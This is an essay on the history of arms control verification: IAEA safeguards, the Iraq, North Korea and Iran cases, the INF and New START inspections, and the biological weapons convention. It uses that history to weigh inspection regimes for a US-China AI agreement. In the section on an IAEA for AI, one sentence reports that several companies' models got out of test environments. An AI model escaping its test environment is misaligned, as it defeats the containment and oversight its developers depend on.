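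The treaty's effect is hard to separate from that of American pressure, because a government that gave in to Washington usually had to join the treaty, and inspections then let Washington check that it had complied. South Korea, for example, ratified in 1975 while the United States was pressing it to cancel the French plant.

For AI, the history of the NPT supports the view that the two leading powers matter more than the others. The treaty could do without France and China for 22 years because neither had much influence over the countries most likely to build a bomb, but it could hardly have done without the United States or the Soviet Union. However, the superpowers were agreeing to restrict other countries. Neither had to give up a warhead, and each wanted its rival's allies to stay non-nuclear. A cap on AI training would restrict the United States and China themselves. A closer equivalent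 of the NPT would be a deal in which Washington and Beijing kept their own most advanced systems and cooperated to stop anyone else from building such systems.

### What the statistics show

Researchers have tried many times to measure the treaty's effect by comparing members with non-members. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that of 13 earlier quantitative studies, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

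The treaty's effect is hard to judge because countries choose whether to join. Some never wanted nuclear weapons and give up nothing they want by signing. Others want them but join under pressure, and inspections then make the weapons harder to build. In a third group, a new government regrets that its predecessor signed but stays in because it fears the alarm that leaving would cause. The treaty restrains only the last two groups, and they are hard to tell from the first because every government has a reason to claim that it never wanted nuclear weapons.

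Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, given its circumstances. They then matched each country-year (one country in one year) inside the treaty with one outside it that looked very similar, and compared the two. The estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it, about a sixth as high.

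Matching can only account for differences that researchers can measure, and a government that secretly wants a bomb tries to hide it. Another weakness is that historians disagree about when several secret programmes began and ended. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. CSIS considers theirs the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that the existing data can settle the question.

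Even if the whole effect is real, the study cannot separate the effect of inspections from that of the pressure that came with them, because it measures membership as a whole. The treaty has also always included the superpowers, so although the study is decent evidence that arms control treaties can change behaviour, it is little help in deciding whether one could work without the leading states.

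### How safeguards work

A country that joins the treaty as a non-nuclear state concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It first declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each facility that handles it, then reports every significant change.

The second step is bookkeeping. The agency treats each facility, or part of one, as an account with deposits and withdrawals. At intervals the operator measures what is physically there, inspectors check the measurements, and the agency calculates

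material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 40 and ships 30. It should have 110 kg. If it has 108, then 2 kg are unaccounted for. Someone may have taken them, but they may also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off.

The agency's threshold for concern is a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It aims to detect the diversion of that much material within a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon. This is difficult at large plants. One that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kg, enough for ten bombs.

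Inspectors rely on seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it, and a camera over a storage pond records whether anyone has moved the fuel. Without them, inspectors would have to measure everything again on each visit. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge", and it can be slow to rebuild once lost.

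During an inspection, inspectors compare the operator's records with its reports, count and weigh items, and take samples for analysis elsewhere. Routine inspections cover only agreed points in declared facilities. The agency can ask for a special inspection of other locations, but rarely does.

If there is a problem and the country does not resolve it, the director general reports to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries. The board can vote that the country is in noncompliance and refer it to the UN Security Council. Only the council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto them.

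The five recognized nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept these inspections. Each has instead made a "voluntary offer", under which it lists civilian facilities, the IAEA picks a few to inspect, and the state can take sites off the list. The offers were meant to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. IAEA inspectors do not count American warheads for China or Chinese warheads for the United States. Rivals who wanted to check each other's weapons had to negotiate separate treaties.

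### Iraq: missed, then found, then not believed

Iraq was a party to the treaty when it set out to build a bomb. Through the 1980s inspectors visited its declared fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre, south-east of Baghdad, and found everything in order. Iraq was secretly working on weapons in other buildings at the same site, which the inspectors had no right to enter. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it also began a crash programme to turn the safeguarded reactor fuel into a weapon between two inspections, but it lost the Gulf War before it could finish.

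The Security Council then gave inspectors far wider powers, and in 1991 they uncovered a large uranium enrichment programme that neither the agency nor Western intelligence had properly understood. Panda and LaRoche count Israeli air strikes among the things that ended Iraq's programme, but after Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq moved to enriching uranium in secret.

Accounting for declared material had worked as designed, but it could not detect material that nobody had declared. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplement that more than 140 countries have accepted. It extends what these countries must declare to include uranium mines, research and the manufacture of key equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can also visit more locations, usually at 24 hours' notice and under managed access, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces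 of nuclear material.

The inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, under threat of an American invasion. By 7 March 2003 they had made 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's head, told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived weapons programme. Aluminium tubes that Washington had linked to enrichment were probably for rockets, and documents describing a purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. Vice President Cheney said ElBaradei was wrong. The invasion began within two weeks, and the American team that searched the country afterwards concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

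Panda and McKeon observe that the more harm a technology could do in the wrong hands, the harder it is for a government to ignore worst cases. That was part of the trouble in 2003, because inspectors who found nothing in Iraq could have looked in the wrong place, and Iraq had deceived inspectors before. Many in Washington also wanted to remove Saddam Hussein whatever the inspectors found. The inspections did carry weight with France, Germany and Russia, which cited them when they refused to support the war.

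### North Korea: caught, and not stopped

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. The inspectors took samples, which pointed to several operations over several years. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so inspectors could tell from the amount of americium in the waste how long ago North Korea had separated the plutonium.

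The United States then gave the agency satellite pictures of two sites where North Korea seemed to have hidden the waste. The agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the treaty. The board referred the case to the Security Council, which did little beyond asking North Korea to reconsider.

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. For eight years inspectors monitored the frozen facilities with seals and cameras. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment as well, and the deal collapsed. North Korea removed the seals and expelled the inspectors that December, then left the treaty the next month. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

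The inspectors detected North Korea's violation early, using a laboratory technique that it evidently had not expected. But nobody was prepared to impose a penalty large enough to stop North Korea, because it could threaten Seoul with artillery and China was unwilling to let its neighbour collapse.

### Iran: from the closest inspections to almost none

The most thorough inspections any country has accepted in peacetime were probably those in Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal with the United States, China, Russia and three European powers. Iran agreed to keep its uranium below 3.67% enrichment (a bomb needs about 90%) and to hold no more than 300 kg of it. Inspectors monitored the enrichment plants continuously, along with the workshops that made centrifuge parts and the mills that processed uranium ore. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol, and any dispute over a request to visit a site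 was limited to 24 days.

The agency repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 anyway, objecting that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 and removed cameras in 2022.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in noncompliance over its long-standing failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States soon joined. By the agency's estimate, Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than ten significant quantities.

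Nobody outside Iran now knows where all of the uranium is. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that the strikes had destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and that Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium is still at one site. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), Iran declared another enrichment facility, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, but the attack stopped the visit, and the agency still does not know the facility's exact location.

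Each side blames the other for the deadlock. Iran's ambassador to the agency called safe access "materially impossible" after the strikes, while the Western powers cite the agency's view that no technical obstacle remains. The United States and Israel struck nuclear sites again in the war that began in February 2026. In November an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The agency has proposed that inspectors return gradually. In its November report, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material. It has not found that Iran did so, but a hostile government may not care much about the difference.

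The Security Council has handled Iran's two referrals very differently. The rules were the same both times, but the great powers no longer agreed by the second. After the first referral, in 2006, the council demanded that Iran halt some of its nuclear work, and it imposed sanctions when Iran refused. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the agency's board voted for the second on 9 September 2026 by 23 to 3. Russia and China were among the three, and both can veto anything the council might do. In October, Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, had told the council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access.

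The enrichment plants that Israel and the United States bombed were under safeguards, so Iran had given the IAEA their designs and let inspectors visit. Intelligence services could no doubt have found the plants without the IAEA. But inspections did not protect Iran's declared sites, and other governments may remember that when they decide whether to declare their AI data centres.

### An IAEA for AI

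In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and several colleagues proposed that advanced AI would eventually need something like the IAEA. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also took up the idea (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has cited the agency as an example (AI Frontiers, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*). Haydn Belfield, a researcher at DeepMind, has suggested a version closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which only states with good enough domestic regulation could have powerful chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on the nuclear comparison.

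An agency closely modeled on the IAEA could be useful for countries that import their chips. The United States and its partners control most of the supply, so they could require buyers to accept inspections. According to CyberScoop, the IAEA also rewards countries that renounce the bomb by helping them benefit from peaceful nuclear energy. An AI agency could similarly offer access to computing power or advanced models.

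An AI treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty would do little about the United States and China. If they had the same status as the nuclear-weapon states, they would choose which of their data centres to open to inspectors, while countries such as Brazil and Japan would have to accept full inspections. If the two also accepted full inspections, the agency would be doing something the IAEA has never done in a leading nuclear power. The agency would refer any finding against either country to the UN Security Council, where both have a veto. An AI treaty could send such findings to another body, but its members would still have to decide what action they were willing to take against a superpower.

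Panda and LaRoche's objections go beyond membership. Inspectors can track and count nuclear material much more easily than the ingredients of AI. Governments built the bomb and still control it, whereas private companies build AI, under commercial pressure and faster than regulators can follow. Nuclear technology has a fairly narrow range of uses, while AI is spreading into almost every industry. There has also been no AI equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. When several companies disclosed that their models had got out of test environments, officials in Washington were alarmed, but most people's lives went on as before. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes two experts who say that nuclear weapons have nothing comparable to the public release of a powerful model that anyone can use and improve.

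The difficulty of counting seems the most serious of these, although it applies more to models than to chips, because anyone can copy a model in minutes. Advanced chips are scarce physical objects that only a few factories can make, so an agency could account for them much as the IAEA does for uranium. The accounts would not show what the chips had been computing. North Korea's nuclear waste held traces of what had been done to it, but a chip holds no record of its past computations unless someone has arranged for one in advance.

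The point about Hiroshima is weaker than it sounds, because the bombing did not quickly produce a system of control. The first American control plan, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed in the United Nations. The IAEA opened in 1957, and its inspectors got their broad mandate only after 1970. On that timetable, a shock would come much too early or much too late to help with AI.

Perry World House concedes that rapid change and private ownership are real obstacles to agreements on AI but considers them "frequently overstated". It argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, even when the technology itself changes fast, so an agreement reached now would stay relevant for years. And because companies develop AI commercially, some of the standards and tests that a treaty could refer to are already public, unlike those of secret weapons programmes. This is a good answer for military uses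 of AI, which are Perry World House's subject, and especially for AI in nuclear forces. It does not help much with a cap on training, because a model could be dangerous as soon as it is trained, before any army has learned to use it.

Others defend the comparison as a source of ideas rather than institutions. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), argues that arms control concepts can improve AI policy. Drawing on the nuclear arms race, it also warns that unchecked competition will spread unsafe technology faster. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, borrows the Cold War strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike one, but either can raise the risk of an accident. Panda and LaRoche could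 accept most of this, since they too regard nuclear history as a useful place to start and object only to treating it as a template. By contrast, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) argues that putting AI on the same scale of threat as nuclear weapons distorts the whole conversation about regulation.

LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast that followed the essay, that governing AI at home is both more urgent and harder than building international frameworks. The IAEA's procedures give this view some support. Every country under comprehensive safeguards must run a national system that accounts for its nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check that system's records. Governments would need a similar system for large training runs before an international inspector had anything to check.

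## US-Soviet missile treaties: rivals inspecting each other

From 1988 to 2020, American and Soviet (later Russian) officers inspected each other's missile bases. The Soviet Union had refused such inspections for the previous four decades. No agency like the IAEA was involved, and each government judged for itself what its own inspectors had found. These inspections are the closest precedent the United States and China would have for checking each other's AI data centres.

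### Forty years of refusal

From the first proposals for nuclear control, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Under the Baruch Plan of June 1946, the United States would have given up its atomic weapons in stages, as an international control system came into operation. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and then discussing how to check compliance. Allan Krass's *The politics of verification* (SIPRI, 1985) follows this disagreement through the next four decades. The Americans thought a promise to disarm was empty without inspection, while the Soviets regarded inspection without disarmament as spying. During the test-ban talks, the Soviet ambassador Tsarapkin compared the argument to a quarrel over how to store a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods.

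The Soviet fear had some basis. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", a plan to let each country's aircraft photograph the other's territory. Krass accepts that Washington feared a surprise attack and wanted reassurance. But the United States already had enough weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces. It mainly lacked accurate information about where to aim them, which the flights would have supplied. Because the Soviet Union was weaker, it had more to lose from exposure.

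American demands for inspection were not always sincere either. Krass cites a tally in which 20 of 22 American arms control proposals and six of nine Soviet ones included intrusive monitoring, but each side made some of its proposals expecting the other to refuse. President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed a ban on missiles with multiple warheads. His chief negotiator later wrote that Nixon must have known the demand had little chance. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would like Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

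### Stockholm, 1986

Moscow first gave way on inspections in talks about troops rather than missiles. Thirty-five states met in Stockholm from January 1984 to reduce the fear of surprise attack in Europe, mainly by announcing military exercises in advance and inviting observers. In August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, told the conference that his country would accept on-site inspections. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*, he offered two a year, in Soviet aircraft and away from restricted military areas. NATO wanted five, in aircraft from neutral countries. The final agreement required each state to accept up to three a year, with no right to refuse.

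Akhromeyev had fought the concession he was sent to announce. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, credits the concession to three men who overcame resistance from the armed forces and the KGB: Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the Soviet Union since March 1985; his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze; and the negotiator in Stockholm, Oleg Grinevsky. Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016) recount in *Trust or verification?* that Akhromeyev repeatedly accused Grinevsky of "state treason" in Politburo meetings.

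So few inspections could do little to prevent a surprise attack. Lundin considers the agreement a breakthrough in principle, and says armed forces in several countries besides the Soviet Union had resisted it. President Reagan also welcomed the agreement, but said in a statement (Reagan Library, 1986) that a treaty to cut forces would need very different inspections.

### Destroying missiles in front of the enemy

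The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles and launchers, with numbers, locations and dimensions, and inspectors then compared what they saw with the lists. General Roland Lajoie's *The INF Treaty* describes the five kinds of inspection that the new American agency he led carried out.

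| Inspection | When | What inspectors did |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | July and August 1988 | Checked the lists at every site |
| Elimination | Until mid-1991 | Watched the other side destroy its missiles |
| Close-out | When a base gave up its missiles | Confirmed that it could no longer support them |
| Short-notice | A yearly quota for 13 years | Rechecked listed sites, including closed ones |
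| Factory gate | Continuously for 13 years | Checked what left one plant in each country |

The Americans had 60 days to visit 133 Soviet facilities, so they averaged two inspections a day. Soviet officers at first said that the SS-20, the missile Washington feared most, was too unstable to leave its canister. Eventually they took one out and separated its two stages, and the Americans measured and weighed the stages with their own equipment.

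The Soviets blew up most of their missiles but destroyed 72 SS-20s by launching them. The Americans burned the fuel out of their Pershing rockets and sawed their cruise missiles in half. Both countries first removed the warheads, which the treaty let them keep. By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the Americans had by then made more than 400 inspections and the Soviets more than 230.

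The permanent inspections at factory gates came about almost by accident. A former inspector explains in The American Conservative that American negotiators wanted a permanent presence at Votkinsk, in the Urals, when the Soviets still hoped to keep some SS-20 missiles. Once Moscow agreed to scrap them all, this seemed unnecessary, because even one SS-20 would be a violation and there would be no permitted stock to count. But Votkinsk also assembled the SS-25, a legal intercontinental missile whose second stage was within six inches of being identical to the SS-20's. So thirty Americans moved to Votkinsk, and thirty Soviets moved to a rocket plant in Magna, Utah.

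The Americans at Votkinsk had to tell two missiles apart, so they stopped and measured every railcar that could hold a missile. They could also have a canister opened and look inside eight times a year, and in 1989 they were preparing to install an X-ray machine big enough for a railcar.

Washington also realized it had secrets to protect. Savranskaya and Blanton write in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that in March 1987 Moscow offered inspections anytime and anywhere, which was more than the United States would accept. That month Michael Krepon, an American arms control specialist, wondered in the Los Angeles Times (1987) whether the benefits of permanently hosting Soviet inspectors on American soil would outweigh the risk of espionage. The final treaty confined inspectors to the listed sites. Lajoie said his teams could report with great certainty what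 was happening there, but that satellites, which covered the whole country, were by far the more important tool.

### New START as a routine

The 1991 START treaty extended similar inspections to intercontinental missiles, submarines and bombers. Its successor, New START, entered into force in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Under New START, Americans no longer monitored the gate of the Votkinsk missile plant. The Bush administration had agreed to end that monitoring, and Russia refused to restore it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that the United States could watch for it by satellite.

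Every missile and heavy bomber carried a unique identifier, and the two countries kept a shared database of where each one was. When one moved or changed status, its owner notified the other side. The two countries exchanged 1,800 notifications in the first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A false notification was risky because an inspector might later find the missile in the wrong place.

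Each country could make 18 inspections a year. The U.S. State Department lists ten "Type One" visits, to bases with deployed weapons, and eight "Type Two" visits, to places that held only non-deployed ones. Both countries used their full quota in the first year and kept doing so. They had made 328 inspections between them when the pandemic stopped the visits in March 2020.

The United States gave Russia at least 32 hours' notice before landing a team of up to ten for a Type One visit to a missile base. The team named the base only after landing, and the base then had to stop moving missiles in and out. When the team arrived there, Russian officers told it how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The Americans picked one missile, and the Russians opened its nose section or took it to a building where the team could look.

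The inspectors saw a platform holding objects, each under a cover. They counted the objects and compared the total with the number the Russians had just declared. If the Russians said an object was a decoy or some other harmless part, the team could use a radiation detector to confirm that it was not nuclear. The covers hid the shape of the warheads, and the team did not learn their design or explosive power. At the end, the two team leaders signed a factual report. Officials in Washington decided whether it showed a violation, and a joint commission of the two governments discussed anything unclear.

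Checking just one missile per visit can expose widespread cheating. Suppose Russia had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten. A single random check would have a 10% chance of finding one of these. If inspectors checked a missile on all ten Type One visits in a year, the chance of at least one discovery would be 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%, and over two years it would be 88%. Smaller-scale cheating would be harder to catch, but would also gain Russia less.

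This worked because missiles are large and hard to alter quickly, and because inspectors could count warheads without learning how they work. The main technical question for a US-China treaty is probably whether AI has an equivalent of the covered warhead, something inspectors can check without seeing the secrets underneath.

### Did the inspections create trust?

At the signing of the INF Treaty, Reagan quoted a Russian proverb, "trust but verify", and Gorbachev pointed out that he repeated it at every meeting, according to RUSI's *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute*. It is unclear from the proverb whether trust makes verification possible or the other way round. American officials had generally treated verification as a substitute for trust. On that view, two governments that expect each other to cheat can still make a deal if the inspections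 are good enough.

Wheeler and his co-authors argue the reverse, that Gorbachev let inspectors in because he had come to believe Reagan would not exploit the opening. The two men met in Geneva in November 1985 and each promised not to seek military superiority. The Stockholm concession followed the next year. After their meeting in Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev never again spoke of Reagan in private as he had before, according to his aide Anatoly Chernyaev. In June 1987 Gorbachev accepted inspections at missile factories and stores. Reagan's government offered few concessions in return, but it did not take advantage of the Soviet ones or gloat about them.

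Wheeler and colleagues agree that economic weakness helped Gorbachev win support at home, but think his likeliest rivals for the leadership in 1985 would probably have chosen confrontation. If so, the failing Soviet economy might not have led another leader to make concessions. I see no reason to doubt their account, though the evidence that trust in particular mattered is weaker.

Some of this history comes from memoirs, which can describe events more favorably than records from the time. In his memoirs, Gorbachev calls an April 1987 meeting with Secretary of State George Shultz a milestone, but at the time he complained to the Politburo that Shultz had brought nothing new.

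Calculation also played a part. Savranskaya and Blanton describe the treaty as a story of growing trust, but they also report that Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev persuaded him, in a February 1987 memorandum, to negotiate on INF separately. Yakovlev argued that Gorbachev needed a quick agreement on these missiles first if he wanted a larger deal on strategic weapons while Reagan was still president.

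The trust did not extend far beyond the leaders, either. In April 1987 Gorbachev agreed to scrap the SS-23, a new missile that the Soviets had tested to only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's minimum range. Akhromeyev was invited to the meeting only after the decision. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". He lost his job that May, after a West German amateur pilot flew through Soviet air defences and landed in central Moscow.

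Political change at the top does seem to have come first. But Wheeler and his co-authors concede that even two leaders who trusted each other could not have won over the sceptics in their own governments without strict inspections.

Many participants thought that the inspections themselves then built confidence. Lajoie recalled American inspectors stepping inside an SS-20 canister at a secret Soviet test site to get out of the rain. Four years earlier, when he was a military attaché, he would have been in serious trouble for coming within 100 miles of it. He expected the visits to bring more contact, understanding and predictability. But nearly everything in US-Soviet relations was improving in those years, so it is hard to tell how much the inspections contributed to that confidence.

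Krass had given reasons for doubt before any of this happened. He describes an experiment in which students supervised two workers but could closely watch only one. Although both workers produced the same amount, almost all the supervisors judged the unwatched one more trustworthy, since the other might have been working only because someone was watching. When inspectors find nothing wrong, a suspicious government may likewise think that the other side behaves only when watched, or cheats somewhere else.

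New START is a better test because relations were getting worse. Each side went on inspecting the other for six years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The inspections evidently required little trust once they had become routine, but they did not stop the relationship from collapsing. In August 2022, six months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia blocked American inspections. The United States found Russia in noncompliance in January 2023, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States stopped sending most notifications that June. Without inspections, it was harder to settle whether Russia was complying with the warhead limit, and by then the State Department had reported that Russia might have exceeded it, according to The Washington Times (2023).

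### The country that was not there

China never belonged to any of these treaties. For a long time this hardly mattered, because its arsenal was small.

INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001, though the ban remained. The United States later accused Russia of developing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in August 2019, citing the alleged breach as its legal ground. But President Trump had also complained that China could build missiles that the United States could not, and most of China's land-based missiles were in the banned range. The alleged breach was probably enough to endanger the treaty, but China's absence gave Washington a reason not to try very hard to save it. In 2024 the US Army took a launcher for missiles in the formerly banned range to the Philippines.

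New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, but Trump did not accept. Perry World House names the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's build-up as key obstacles to an extension. In the Geneva speech in which he accused China of a secret nuclear test, Thomas DiNanno also complained that China had used the years of American and Russian restraint to expand its arsenal and was on course to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to NDTV's *US Accuses China Of Conducting 'Secret Nuclear Tests'*. Some observers quoted in Prothom Alo's *China rejected calls to enter nuclear talks after US-Russia treaty lapses* put more of the blame on the Trump administration for sidelining its career diplomats. A one-year extension would have left time to approach China, although Russia was no longer admitting inspectors.

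China says it refuses three-way limits because its forces are on a "totally different scale". It has at least 600 warheads and adds about 100 a year, while the United States and Russia together hold more than 80% of the world's total. Beijing says those two countries should cut first. A proportional freeze would keep China permanently behind, while an equal ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would let it more than double its arsenal, which Washington is unlikely to welcome. Secrecy is probably another reason. A small force survives partly because an enemy does not know where all of it is, so inspections would harm China more than the United States, as Open Skies would have harmed the Soviet Union in 1955. China might object to an AI cap and to AI inspectors on the same grounds.

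Adding one country also leads to demands for others. When the United States asked for China to join arms talks, Russia asked for Britain and France to join too. Britain replied that the talks should focus on the three largest arsenals. An AI treaty between the United States and China could face the same problem if a third country caught up, and the two members might then see rules that bind only them as a handicap.

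On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They did not set any limits or agree on steps towards them, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump told Fox News that morning that when the Chinese are asked to stop building weapons, they ask whether the United States will give up 2,000 of its own.

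In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the outcome useful but "woefully insufficient". He notes that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held a nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. However, Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate. That may be a sign of movement, but no negotiations on limits had begun as of early December.

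## The biological and chemical weapons conventions: the same members, with and without inspectors

China stayed out of the missile treaties, but like the United States and Russia it belongs to the conventions that ban biological and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had 189 parties in May 2025, according to CBW Events (2025). The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has 193, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Both ban a whole class of weapons for every party, without the exception that the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes for five states. Only the chemical convention has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Comparing the two conventions is therefore a rough test of what inspectors add once the great powers have joined.

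### The Soviet programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it, partly because nuclear weapons seemed to make biological ones unnecessary. The convention that followed forbids parties to develop or keep germs and toxins in kinds or amounts that peaceful work does not justify. A laboratory may hold anthrax to test a vaccine, so whether it is violating the convention depends largely on what the anthrax is for. A party that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

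The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme almost as soon as it had signed the Biological Weapons Convention. In about 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat and the military institutes together employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom worked on turning anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government said in 1980 that it was suspicious, but it had no right to send anyone to investigate, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, took a team to the city in 1992. That same year President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. The team mapped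 where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and farm animals had died further along the same line. Inspectors with a right of entry could probably have drawn that map within weeks.

Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme mainly from defectors, starting with Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Leningrad institute, who reached Britain in 1989. By then the Soviet Union had been cheating for about 16 years on a treaty it had helped write, so having the great powers as members was not enough to ensure compliance.

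The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, from a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing binding, because a limit that nobody can verify restrains only the states that honour it. But the United States lost little by complying with the biological weapons convention, since it had already given up the weapons for its own reasons. A state that secretly trained a decisive AI system while its rival held back would gain far more, so the warning would apply more strongly to AI limits if they proved as hard to verify.

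### Visits without a yardstick

After Pasechnik's defection, the American and British governments pressed Moscow privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. A Soviet team toured American sites that December. It included Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's second in command, who had long assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Alibek later wrote that he saw only abandoned or peaceful facilities, and that his superiors wanted the opposite reported.

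In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on further visits, first to non-military sites and later to military ones. Western teams went to several Russian plants in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams visited sites in the United States and Britain, including a Pfizer factory in Indiana that the US Army had built during the Second World War to make biological weapons. The Russians treated its history as grounds for suspicion. Negotiators then failed to agree on rules for visiting the military sites, and the process collapsed in the mid-1990s. Western inspectors never entered the main Russian military laboratories.

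The missile inspections of the same years went much better, partly because relations were warmer when they began, but also because missile inspectors could check what they found against a list. The tanks that grow vaccine can also grow anthrax, so visitors to a vaccine plant had to guess what its managers intended, and people who distrusted each other guessed differently.

### The protocol that Washington rejected

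From 1995 the parties to the biological convention negotiated a protocol that would have added checks to it. The 2001 draft, about 200 pages long, would have required countries to declare their biodefence laboratories and certain other facilities. A new organisation would have visited some of these facilities at random and investigated suspected violations.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other parties that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. Mahley said the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. American officials also feared for the export controls that Western countries coordinated outside the convention. Daley lists commercial confidentiality,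 biodefence and export controls among the disputes that sank the negotiations. Many of Washington's allies thought imperfect checks were better than none, but they did not go ahead without the United States.

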